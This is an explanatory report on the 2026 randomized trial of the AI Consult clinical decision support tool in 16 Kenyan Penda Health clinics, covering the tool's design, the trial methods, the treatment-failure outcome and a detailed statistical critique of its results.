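# Patient outcomes in the 2026 AI Consult trial in 16 Kenyan clinics

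## The clinics, the tool and the question

AI Consult is a program that reads a clinician's notes during a patient's visit and flags possible mistakes. In 2025, researchers tested in 16 Kenyan clinics whether patients do better when their clinician has the tool. Independent physicians rated the notes of clinicians who had it higher, but the researchers found no statistically significant change in treatment failure, which they defined by a list of bad events within 14 days of a visit, such as a return with the same symptoms or an unplanned trip to a hospital.

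*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reported these results in Nature Medicine on 26 June 2026. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. When it launched, PATH (2025), the global health non-profit that sponsored it, noted that most earlier tests of such tools had used simulated cases or old records. PATH's plain-language summary of the plan, *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), describes the aim as reducing the number of patients who have to come back with an unresolved problem or who need emergency care.

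Patient outcomes are a demanding test because good advice helps a patient only if the clinician sees it, agrees and acts on it, the patient follows the treatment, and the illness is one that treatment changes. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, a press release from the day of publication, the senior author Bilal Mateen called patient benefit "the hardest question about AI in healthcare".

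### Penda Health and its clinical officers

The 16 clinics belong to Penda Health, a social enterprise that began work in Nairobi in 2012. Fifteen are in Nairobi County and one is in neighbouring Kiambu. They offer primary and urgent care 24 hours a day, mostly in low- and middle-income neighbourhoods, and together handle more than 1,000 visits a day (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). The Nairobi clinics have a laboratory and a pharmacy on site, so a patient can see a clinician, have a blood test and collect medicine in one visit.

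The clinician is usually a clinical officer, who has completed a three-year diploma in clinical medicine and a year of supervised internship. Clinical officers diagnose, prescribe and refer without a doctor present, and Kenya relies on them because doctors are scarce. Agweyu and colleagues note that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A clinical officer with a puzzling case often has nobody senior to ask. The same article cites an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system.

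Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, described the appeal of a second opinion in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). The story, from the US public radio network NPR, ran on 23 July 2026 and brought the trial to a wide public. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour. When a four-month-old boy came in with a fever and a stuffy nose, Njeri took it for a cold. A yellow box on the screen flagged the boy's raised heart rate and advised checking his heart. Njeri heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed that the boy had been born with a heart defect. By Njeri's own account, the clinician would normally have missed it and the boy "would have just gone home". Clinicians who have had a case like this understandably want to keep the tool. Finding out how often such catches happen, and whether they are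 frequent enough to show up in the health of thousands of patients with coughs and stomach upsets, requires counting.

### From a button to a background check

Penda had tried computerized advice before AI Consult. The company moved to an electronic record system, EasyClinic, in 2017, and in 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees that gave reminders for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though other quality work at the time contributed. Clinical officers see nearly every kind of condition, but the trees covered only a narrow range because somebody had to write one for each.

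A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can comment on any case a clinician can describe in writing. Penda introduced its first version of AI Consult in February 2024. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose what to get feedback on, such as the documentation or the patient's management, and received a structured reply. Penda's quality team scored 100 randomly chosen replies on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 of them a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. It could not score the remaining reply because the patient's record contained too little information.

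The replies were good, but clinicians asked for them in only about 60% of visits, and the team found many cases where clinicians didn't act on correct advice. A tool that runs only on request can also miss errors, because a clinician who has overlooked something has no particular reason to ask for a check.

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, removed the button. The check now runs in the background of every visit and interrupts only when it finds something serious. Korom and colleagues studied its rollout to half of the clinicians in 15 of the clinics, from January to April 2025. Agweyu and colleagues then tested "version 2.0" in the trial, and they describe the rollout study's tool as almost identical to theirs. Much of this report's description of how the tool works comes from the rollout study, so the tool in the trial may differ slightly.

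### What happens during a visit

The clinician types the main complaint, history and examination, tests, diagnosis and medicines into the record as usual. Each time the cursor leaves one of these fields, a trigger programmers call "focus out", the record system requests a check. Penda had first considered running the check only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. Korom and colleagues explain that by then the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to take it back.

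The request contains the record of the visit so far, both structured fields and free text, without names, contact details or national identification numbers. It goes to GPT-4o, a language model made by the US company OpenAI. Each check starts a new conversation, so the model has no access to the advice it gave earlier in the visit. That may be one reason a clinician in the rollout complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management".

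The model receives the patient's data and a long set of instructions, or prompt, which differs for each stage of the visit. The prompts describe the setting, summarize Kenyan guidelines and Penda's protocols, define three levels of severity (red, yellow and green) and give worked examples of each. In the prompt for vital signs, a severe headache with a blood pressure of 180/110 is red, because it could be an emergency. A four-year-old with mild abdominal pain and no arm measurement, which is used to check for malnutrition, is yellow. A sore throat with normal readings is green.

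These definitions are written in ordinary prose and are sometimes inconsistent. One passage of the vital-signs prompt classifies a breathing complaint without a recorded breathing rate as yellow, but another passage and one of the examples classify it as red. In such cases, the color depends on the model. Penda also tuned the wording by trial and error. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts over so many missing details of the patient's history that clinicians could not realistically have acted on them all, so Penda loosened the threshold.

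The model sends back a colour, a reason and a suggested action. After Penda reworked the software early in the rollout, this took under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, which Penda added because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was still coming. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before going on.

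After acknowledging an alert, the clinician can accept the suggestion, change it or disregard it. If the clinician alters the entry, the check runs again on the new version. The patient never sees the screen. The clinician can also copy parts of the suggested text into the notes, so later grades of those notes may partly reflect the tool's text.

In one of the real cases that Korom and colleagues printed, a 17-month-old child had watery diarrhoea, and a stool test found no parasites. The clinician diagnosed gastroenteritis and prescribed rehydration salts, zinc and metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills certain parasites. AI Consult then showed a red alert. It recommended continuing the fluids and zinc but stopping the metronidazole, because the drug has no place in uncomplicated gastroenteritis without a parasitic infection. The clinician deleted the prescription for it. This was better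 medicine, but the child would quite possibly have recovered within two weeks either way, in which case a count of treatment failures would not reflect the correct alert.

The tool can check only what somebody has typed into the record. Njeri's record included her raised heart rate. If nobody had measured it, the model could at most have flagged the missing reading.

### The model and its settings

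Penda used a general-purpose model with a detailed prompt instead of training its own medical model, so it can easily switch to a newer or cheaper model. It chose GPT-4o partly for speed. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can do better on hard medical questions, but Penda judged that their advice would arrive after the clinician had made a decision.

Agweyu and colleagues report that the model ran with a temperature of 0.1, a top-p of 1.0 and a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. At a temperature of 1, it picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. A temperature of 0.1 raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the tenth power, so a token twice as likely as another becomes about a thousand times as likely. The model nearly always picks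 the most likely token, so the same record should produce much the same advice each time. Top-p can be set to exclude unlikely tokens, but a value of 1.0 excludes none. The limit of 1,024 tokens allows a reply of roughly 750 English words, far more than a typical alert needs.

The article identifies the model as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, but the first patients enrolled on 22 April 2025, before a May release could have checked their records. OpenAI first released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the year may be a mistake, or Penda may have changed to a newer release during the trial. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the date. It matters somewhat because releases under the same name can behave differently, and a change partway through would mean that early and late patients in the AI group did not get quite the same tool.

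### The statistics, with an invented example

Suppose a small trial has 20 clinicians, each of whom sees 100 patients. A computer randomly picks ten clinicians to work with AI Consult, and the other ten work without it. This is called cluster randomization, because each clinician's patients are assigned together as a cluster. The tool could instead be switched on and off from one patient to the next. But clinicians could then apply what they learned from an alert to later patients seen without the tool, which would make its effect harder to measure.

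The odds of a bad outcome are the number of patients who had one divided by the number who did not. If 20 of 1,000 patients in the AI group and 30 of 1,000 in the control group had a bad outcome, the odds would be 20/980 with AI and 30/970 without. The odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without, which is 0.66 in this example. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means bad outcomes were less common with AI. When bad outcomes are this rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages (2% over 3%, or 0.67).

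Ten fewer events could easily be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, and in this example it runs from about 0.37 to 1.17, or from a large benefit to a modest harm. This interval is too narrow because it treats all 2,000 patients as independent. One careless clinician can add several bad outcomes, so 100 patients of one clinician provide less information than 100 patients of 100 clinicians. An analysis that accounts for this clustering usually produces a wider interval.

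Since the interval includes 1, the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention. The P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the tool had no effect. Here it is about 15%, and researchers normally require less than 5%. A non-significant result does not prove that a treatment has no effect. With ten times as many patients and the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between about 0.55 and 0.79, and the result would be significant even though the tool was no more effective.

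Chance can also place more of one group's clinicians in clinics with sicker patients. If that happened to the AI group in the example, the raw counts would make the tool look worse than it is. An adjusted odds ratio comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between clinics and clinicians. In the Kenyan trial, the raw figures showed treatment failure to be slightly more common in the AI group, at 2.2% against 2.0%, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

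### Who ran the trial and who paid for it

PATH launched the trial on 11 March 2025 with Penda Health, the University of Birmingham and the Kenya Paediatric Research Consortium (Keprecon), a non-governmental research organization. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the foundation had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish. Nature Medicine received the manuscript on 16 December 2025 and accepted it on 2 June 2026.

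Two of the 15 authors, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness of Penda Health, hold stock options in the company. Both helped design the trial, and Korom also helped build AI Consult and extract the trial data from Penda's records. The three authors who planned and carried out the statistical analysis, Paul Mwaniki, Lucinda Archer and Richard Riley, work at research institutions outside Penda. This kept the two option holders out of that analysis, although Penda still had an interest in a good result.

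OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance to develop AI Consult. According to the trial paper, Penda had chosen OpenAI's model before OpenAI offered help, and OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, data collection, analysis or reporting. However, OpenAI paid for the rollout study, and OpenAI staff took part in that study's analysis.

Mateen, who secured the trial's funding, is chief AI officer at PATH and told NPR of plans to bring the tool to health systems around the world. The Gates Foundation also supports NPR's global health team, as Michigan Public discloses in the story.

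## How the trial was designed and what counted as treatment failure

The trial tested AI Consult during ordinary clinic work, and nobody paid or pressed clinicians to follow its advice. Agweyu and colleagues therefore measured the effect of turning the tool on in a clinic network, which may be smaller than the effect it could have if clinicians acted on every good suggestion. When PATH launched the trial, it counted only three randomized trials that had rigorously evaluated AI-based decision tools in Africa. Jonathan Chen, an associate professor of medicine at Stanford University who was not involved in the study, praised it in Michigan Public's story for going "beyond just running simulated" tests.

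### Clinicians and patients

The study's statistician randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to the AI group and 51 to the control group. All were registered, saw outpatients at the clinics and had agreed in writing to take part. The statistician assigned them in blocks of four, six or eight, with half of each block going to each group in random order. This kept the groups nearly equal in size, and varying the block length made the next assignment hard to guess. Clinicians stayed in their group for the whole trial, whichever shifts they worked.

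This procedure balanced the number of clinicians overall, but not the number of patients within each clinic. The Pipeline clinic had 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, while Kawangware had 24 control patients and 329 AI patients. The statistical adjustment for differences between clinics therefore matters a good deal.

Research assistants approached patients before the visit, checked their eligibility and obtained written consent, from a guardian if the patient was a child. They excluded people who came for planned care such as vaccinations, weight checks or routine antenatal visits, people who could not or would not take follow-up calls, and people without the mental capacity to consent. They also excluded anyone who needed emergency stabilization or immediate referral. This avoided delaying urgent care to obtain consent, but it also removed some of the patients whom a mistake would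 harm most.

The patients in the final analysis were mostly young, with 61% between 18 and 55, 23% under five, and only 136 people (1.5%) over 55. About 60% had a fever or an infection. Few patients like these die or are admitted to hospital within two weeks, regardless of who treats them.

### Who knew which group a patient was in

Trials try to keep people from knowing which group a patient is in, a practice called blinding, so that their hopes for a treatment cannot influence what they report. Patients in the Kenyan trial did not know their group. The consent process told them that clinicians would use an AI tool, so some control patients may have assumed that their own clinician was using it.

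The research assistants who made the follow-up calls did not know the clinicians' groups either. The expert panel judged treatment failures from standardized summaries that left out the clinician's group and anything AI Consult had written. Its six members had 10 to 16 years of clinical experience in Kenya.

The clinicians could not be blinded, because they either saw AI Consult's alerts or did not. Knowing that the tool was active could change care apart from the advice itself. For example, a clinician may examine a patient more thoroughly because a program is checking the notes. A clinic that adopted the tool would get any such effect along with the advice.

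Agweyu and colleagues do not say whether the assistants who recruited patients knew which clinicians had AI Consult. Assistants who knew could have unintentionally favoured certain patients for one group. Patients in the two groups had similar ages and diagnoses, so any such effect was probably small.

### The definition, part by part

Treatment failure is a composite outcome, meaning that any one of several events within the 14 days counts as failure. The examples in this table are invented.

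| Component | Example | What it mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Return to primary care with unresolved symptoms | A man comes back on day 5 with the same cough | The course of the illness and the decision to seek care |
| Unplanned move to higher-level or emergency care | A child's breathing worsens and the parents rush to a hospital | Harm to health |
| Delayed or missed referral | A woman with appendicitis reaches a surgeon two days late | A judgment about care |
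| Inappropriate prescription | A patient with a known penicillin allergy receives amoxicillin and develops a rash | A judgment about care |
| Missed diagnosis | A clinician treats pneumonia as a cold | A judgment about care |
| Life-threatening event | A patient has a severe allergic reaction | Harm to health |
| Death | A patient dies on day 9 | Harm to health |

The researchers set criteria in advance for the components that needed clinical judgment and trained the panel to apply them.

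Suppose a 28-year-old woman, Grace, comes to a clinic with a fever and pain when urinating. She agrees to join the study and sees a clinical officer in the AI group, who diagnoses a urinary infection and prescribes an antibiotic. On day 3 a research assistant phones her. According to PATH, the calls covered whether symptoms had improved, whether the patient had sought more care and whether there were other safety concerns. Grace still has a fever but has not sought more care. On day 6 she returns to the clinic, where another clinician changes the antibiotic. By the day 14 call she is well, and she mentions the second visit.

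Two panel members now separately read a summary of Grace's case. Each decides whether the return visit meets the criteria for treatment failure and whether it relates to the original problem. One answers yes to both, but the other suspects a new infection. They discuss the case, and if they still disagree, a third member decides. If the final decision is that the first infection never cleared, Grace counts as one treatment failure, the same as if she had died.

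If Grace had come back with a twisted ankle, the visit would not have counted as treatment failure because it had nothing to do with her infection. Staying at home with a fever for two weeks would not have counted either, because symptoms alone do not meet the published definition, which requires a return visit, a move to other care or an adverse event.

### What the composite mixes together

Combining several kinds of event into one outcome gives a trial more events to count, which is useful when each kind is rare, but the most common and mildest kinds can dominate the total. Although Agweyu and colleagues do not break down the treatment failures by type, hospital admissions and deaths could make up at most about a sixth of them. The rest must be return visits and less serious events, in unknown proportions.

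Return visits are hard to interpret. A patient may come back because the first treatment was wrong, because a viral illness lasted its usual ten days, or because a careful clinician said to return if the fever persisted. If AI Consult prompted clinicians to give that advice more often, it could improve care and also increase the number of treatment failures. A patient who cannot afford a second visit may stay ill without being counted as a treatment failure.

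Another weakness is that the panel judged care only in reported events, which came from the follow-up calls and, where indicated, from checks of clinic records. A wrong diagnosis that caused no noticeable trouble within two weeks would probably never have reached the panel. The same is true of an unnecessary drug that did no visible harm, such as the metronidazole first prescribed for the toddler in the rollout study, even though the definition of treatment failure includes "inappropriate prescription".

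The error reductions that Korom and colleagues report from the rollout imply that physicians found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of visits without the tool. The trial recorded treatment failure in only about 2% of patients, so the panel cannot have been counting most mistakes of the kind the rollout study counted. The primary outcome is best understood as a measure of problems that came to light, whether or not a mistake caused them.

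Finding mistakes that don't show in the clinical notes requires someone to check the patient as well. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tried this at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics then assessed the plans without knowing which came before the feedback and which came after, and the researchers also used laboratory tests. A doctor on site can notice a sign that the first clinician never wrote down, which the Kenyan panel could not do. However, the Kenyan trial was much better suited to tracking what happened to patients afterwards.

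How a trial defines treatment failure can change its result substantially. *Universal versus conditional day 3 follow-up for children with non-severe unclassified fever* compared routine follow-up of every child in an Ethiopian trial with follow-up only when a child needed it. When the researchers counted any reported fever as a treatment failure, there were 90 failures with routine follow-up and 16 with conditional follow-up. When they excluded fever and kept danger signs, hospital admission, death and three specific illnesses, there were 3 failures with routine follow-up and 7 with conditional follow-up. One cluster accounted for 78 of the original 106 failures. The Kenyan definition did not include persistent fever by itself, but it did include return visits, which depend on similar complaints and on local habits.

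### What two weeks can miss

A two-week window suits infections such as pneumonia, where the effects of a wrong treatment often appear within days. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* describes a trial that counted clinical failures only up to day 7. Among more than 28,000 patients, the failure rate was 3.7% at facilities with the tool and 3.8% at facilities without it.

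Many of the possible benefits of AI Consult take longer than two weeks to appear. Untreated high blood pressure can damage the heart and kidneys over years. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance that harms other people. If Njeri had missed the four-month-old boy's heart defect, his fever and stuffy nose might still have cleared up within two weeks, and by this measure the visit would have counted as a success.

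Many of the short-term illnesses get better whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, made this point in the University of Birmingham's press release and argued that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may produce only small changes in outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues also accept that 14 days may have been too short.

### From 17,626 patients to 9,347

About half of the patients whom the assistants screened entered the main analysis. The flow chart that Agweyu and colleagues published gives these numbers:

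| Stage | Patients | Who dropped out at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Screened | 17,626 | |
| Eligible | 10,913 | 6,713 did not meet the criteria |
| Consented | 10,591 | 322 declined |
| Assigned to a group through their clinician | 9,702 | 570 saw clinicians who had not joined the trial, 306 saw clinicians from both groups and 13 had no matching clinic record |
| After withdrawals | 9,691 | 11 withdrew |
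| After loss to follow-up | 9,601 | 90 could not be reached |
| Analysed | 9,347 | 254 saw more than one clinician from the same group |

Of the 90 patients lost to follow-up, 61 were in the AI group (1.2% of that group) and 29 were in the control group (0.6%). If patients were independent of one another, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials, although a problem at one or two clinics could produce it more easily. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the gap. It matters because people who are very ill or have died cannot answer the phone, and the analysis left out patients with no known outcome.

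Even if one in five of the patients lost to follow-up had a treatment failure, ten times the rate among the others, the general picture would not change. The AI group would gain about 12 failures and the control group about 6, which would make AI Consult look slightly worse. Callers phoned unreachable patients every day and could continue until two weeks after follow-up of the last patient ended, so a few patients who enrolled early may have had to recall events from months before.

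Agweyu and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat (ITT), which normally means keeping all patients in the groups to which they were randomly assigned, whatever happens later. This protects the fair comparison that randomization creates. They write in their methods section that patients whose visits departed from the plan were "retained in the ITT analysis", but their results and flow chart show that they removed the 254 patients who saw several clinicians from one group.

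The researchers said they excluded patients who saw more than one clinician because these visits could confuse which patients had been exposed to AI Consult. That reason applies to the 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups, but not to the 254 who saw multiple clinicians from the same group, since their exposure was clear. The researchers may have excluded those 254 because the statistical model requires each patient to be attributed to a single clinician.

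These exclusions could have affected the count of treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues list shift changes, patient preferences and follow-up reviews among the reasons patients saw more than one clinician. If some of those reviews were return visits for the same problem, excluding the patients also excluded treatment failures. The two groups lost similar numbers of patients (130 with AI and 124 without), so a large bias in favour of either is unlikely. Still, "intention-to-treat" is too generous a label for an analysis that leaves these patients out, and one that included them would have been easy to compare with the published analysis.

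### Why the researchers wanted 9,000 patients

The researchers expected 2% of control patients to have a treatment failure and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1%. They wanted 80% power, which means that if the tool really did halve failures, four out of five such trials would find a statistically significant difference. For independent patients, a standard formula gives the number needed in each group:

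(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracketed term measures how much the outcomes vary by chance. The last term is the square of the difference the researchers hoped to detect, so halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

To allow for clustering, the researchers multiplied the required sample size by a design effect of 1.5, which raised it to about 3,500 patients per group. The usual formula for a design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ measures how similar those patients' outcomes are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical). With 90 patients per clinician, a ρ of only about 0.006 is enough to produce a design effect of 1.5.

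The trial needed about 7,700 patients across both groups, allowing for the loss of 10%. Its target was 9,000, or about 90 for each of 100 clinicians.

This plan's weak point was the hope of halving treatment failures. Many patients return because an illness runs its course, and no advice to the clinician can prevent that. The rollout study later found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, so to halve failures, the tool would have had to reduce them by a much larger percentage than it reduced clinicians' errors. By the same formula, the 9,347 patients in the analysis gave the trial about a 90% chance of detecting a halving, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a reduction of a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%.

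Agweyu and colleagues attribute the trial's limited precision partly to having planned for a larger effect than the one they observed. This fits the numbers better than their other explanation, an event rate "lower than anticipated", because 2.0% of control patients had a treatment failure, the rate the researchers had assumed.

### Leakage between the groups

Clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics. A control clinician could hear from a colleague that AI Consult kept flagging a certain antibiotic, and stop prescribing it. Some control clinicians may also have used the tool during the earlier rollout. This leakage makes the groups more alike and hides part of any benefit. If the tool really reduces failures by 30%, and control clinicians pick up a fifth of that improvement from their colleagues, the trial would tend to show a reduction of about 25%.

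Clinicians saw patients in separate rooms, and only the AI group's logins opened AI Consult, which limited the control group's exposure to the tool. A configuration error in the record system once gave some control clinicians temporary access, which the researchers corrected. They recorded 45 violations as a result, about 1% of the control group, which is too few to hide much of a difference between the groups. A separate analysis, meant to include only visits that followed the trial plan, left out 33 control patients and produced the same adjusted odds ratio as the main analysis, 0.77.

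It is harder to measure what clinicians learned from one another. Control clinicians could also use their normal sources of information, and Agweyu and colleagues do not report whether any consulted a public chatbot on a phone.

Assigning whole clinics would have prevented most of this leakage, as in the trial with the seven-day window, which compared entire health facilities. But Penda has only 16 clinics. If patients of the same clinic resembled each other as much as the plan assumed patients of the same clinician would, 560 patients per clinic would mean a design effect of about 4, and the trial would have needed nearly three times as many patients. Accepting some leakage was therefore reasonable.

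### One private network in one city

All the patients came from clinics in and around Nairobi run by a single private company, Penda. The company already had regular audits, peer review and feedback on performance through its record system. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this left less room for improvement, and that AI Consult might help more in places with fewer resources.

That is plausible, but such places may also be less able to use the tool, which depends on an electronic record, a reliable connection and staff who measure and type in vital signs. Its advice to order a test helps little where there is no laboratory. A rural public clinic might have more mistakes for the tool to catch but be less able to correct them, so we cannot tell from the Kenyan result whether the benefit there would be larger or smaller.

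Richard Riley, one of the trial's statisticians, said in the University of Birmingham's release that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply where standards of care are already high. Doctors in wealthier countries see many more old people with several illnesses at once. The trial included only 136 patients over 55, so it provides almost no evidence about such patients.

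## Treatment failure within 14 days

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08, P = 0.13).

Before the adjustment, treatment failure was slightly more common among patients whose clinician had AI Consult. After it, their odds of treatment failure were 23% lower. Neither difference is statistically significant, so the trial did not establish that AI Consult raised or lowered the risk of treatment failure. The evidence leans toward a benefit only to the extent that one trusts the adjustment.

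### The raw counts

The raw odds of treatment failure were 102/4,591 with AI Consult and 94/4,560 without it, a ratio of 1.08. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have had 95 treatment failures, only seven fewer than it did.

The usual formula for the uncertainty of an odds ratio works with its natural logarithm and adds one fraction for each of the four counts:

standard error = √(1/102 + 1/4,591 + 1/94 + 1/4,560) ≈ 0.145

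The 95% confidence interval around 1.08 is 0.81 to 1.43, calculated as 1.96 standard errors in each direction on the log scale. This calculation ignores clustering. With the design effect of 1.5 that the researchers assumed when planning the trial, the interval would be about 0.76 to 1.52.

The two fractions that contain treatment failures make up 98% of the sum. The trial's precision therefore depends almost entirely on the number of treatment failures (196) and very little on the number of patients who had none (9,151). *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports 1,075 clinical failures, more than five times as many. The adjusted ratio of failure percentages in that study was 0.97, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.10. That interval is narrow enough to conclude that the tool made little difference to failures, but the Kenyan interval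 is too wide to conclude the same about AI Consult.

### An uneven spread of patients

With 103 clinicians across 16 clinics, a typical clinic had only six or seven, and some saw many more trial patients than others. Most clinics therefore ended up with a lopsided mix of the two groups, as these examples show:

| Clinic | AI patients | Control patients | Share in the AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 | 93% |
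| Mathare North | 303 | 92 | 77% |
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 | 73% |
| Embakasi | 245 | 238 | 51% |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 | 30% |
| Langata | 64 | 221 | 22% |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 | 13% |

Zimmerman supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. Comparing the two groups' totals therefore partly compares Zimmerman's patients with Pipeline's.

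This is a problem if treatment failure is more common in some places than in others, as it probably is. Some neighbourhoods have sicker patients, and people who live near a clinic may return with a lingering cough that people an hour away would wait out.

### How a total can reverse

In a hypothetical trial with two clinics, treatment failure is common at clinic A, where most patients in the AI group go, and rare at clinic B, where most patients in the control group go.

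| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 (2.1%) |

Patients with AI Consult have a lower rate of treatment failure at both clinic A and clinic B, but a higher rate when the two clinics are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. It happens here because most of the AI group attended the clinic where treatment failure is more common with or without AI Consult.

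The solution is to compare patients within each clinic and then combine the results. The odds ratio is 0.74 at clinic A and 0.77 at clinic B, and a standard averaging method gives 0.75. The raw totals give 1.18. Anyone deciding whether to switch the tool on at either clinic should use 0.75.

Agweyu and colleagues did something similar with a mixed-effects logistic regression. In simplified form, the model is:

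log odds of treatment failure = baseline + b × (1 with AI Consult, 0 without) + clinic term + clinician term

The clinic term is positive for clinics where treatment failure is more common than average and negative where it is less common. The clinician term works the same way for each clinician. The coefficient b measures the remaining difference between the groups, and the adjusted odds ratio is e^b. A ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a b of about −0.26.

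The model assumes that the clinic terms and the clinician terms each follow a bell curve centred on zero. When a clinic or clinician has few treatment failures, the model therefore shrinks its term towards zero. The trial averaged 12 treatment failures per clinic and fewer than two per clinician, so the shrinkage is probably considerable. As a result, the model may have corrected only part of the imbalance between clinics.

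### Whether this explains the Kenyan result

Differences between clinics are the most likely explanation for the gap between 1.08 and 0.77. Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the gap, and their article does not show what caused it. It lists the number of patients in each group at each clinic, but not the number of treatment failures.

The imbalance in patient numbers could have hidden a 23% reduction in treatment failures. According to the published numbers, eight of the 16 clinics had more AI patients than control patients, and these eight saw 70% of the AI group and 32% of the control group. If 3.5% of patients at these clinics and 1.3% at the other eight would have had a treatment failure without AI Consult, the control group would have had 94 failures, as it did. The AI group would have had about 133 without the tool. If the tool prevented 23% of these, about 103 would remain, and the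 actual number was 102.

Those two rates are invented to fit the totals, and other patterns would fit too. The calculation shows only that the spread of patients across clinics could turn a real benefit into a slightly worse raw count if treatment failure was two to three times as common at one set of clinics as at the other. That difference is large but conceivable for an outcome that depends so much on return visits.

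Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed. For example, if one busy clinician in the AI group had seen 300 patients, 20 of whom had a treatment failure, excluding those patients would lower the raw odds ratio from 1.08 to 0.92. The raw ratio gives this clinician the weight of 300 patients, whereas the model would attribute much of the excess to one unusual clinician out of 103. That is sensible if the clinician would have had as many treatment failures without AI Consult, but if the tool had made the clinician worse, the model would partly hide a real harm.

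Agweyu and colleagues promise to publicly deposit patient outcomes and the code needed to replicate their results within 12 months of publication, by late June 2027. Until then, qualified researchers can request the data. A table of treatment failures by clinic and group would show whether the pattern resembles the invented example.

### Whether the researchers planned the adjustment

An adjustment that reverses the direction of a result deserves some suspicion, because researchers who try several models can, even unintentionally, settle on the one they like best. The best protection is to choose the model before seeing the data. In their article, Agweyu and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as prespecified, but they do not describe the adjustment for clinics that way. PATH's plain-language summary of the plan covers the aims and the follow-up calls but not the statistics. Readers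 can check whether the adjustment was prespecified in the full protocol and statistical analysis plan, which are in a public repository.

The researchers are unlikely to have chosen the clinic and clinician terms late to get a convenient result. They used the same terms in all their analyses, including those in which the tool showed no advantage. Because the trial randomized clinicians, the analysis had to account for them in some way, and the planned sample size already did. Adding a term for clinics is common when patients and staff share a building. If the researchers had wanted a favourable result, they could also have put more weight on a different model that came closer to statistical significance.

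The sample size calculation mentions only clustering by clinician. Agweyu and colleagues do not report the result from a model that includes clinicians but not clinics, which would show how much of the shift from 1.08 to 0.77 comes from each. They should have included that analysis in the article because so much depends on it.

### Further analyses of the same 196 treatment failures

The researchers also ran a model that adjusted for more patient and clinician characteristics. According to the notes to their results, these were the patient's age, sex and diagnosis, whether the visit was at night or on a weekend, and how long the clinician had been qualified and had worked at Penda. Another model let the tool's effect vary by clinic and estimated an average.

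| Analysis | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw counts, ignoring clustering | 1.08 | 0.81 to 1.43 |
| Adjusted for clinic and clinician (main analysis) | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Also adjusted for patient and clinician characteristics | 0.72 | 0.50 to 1.03 |
| Effect allowed to vary between clinics | 0.76 | 0.50 to 1.12 |

The three adjusted results agree closely, so the estimate does not depend on one particular list of adjustments. However, they are not independent confirmations, because all three use the same patients and correct for clinics, and an error in the clinic correction would affect them all.

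The model with extra adjustments gave a result of 0.72, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). The groups were already similar in age, sex and diagnosis, so those adjustments had little imbalance to remove. Agweyu and colleagues rightly based their conclusion on the main model, which should be given the most weight when there are several.

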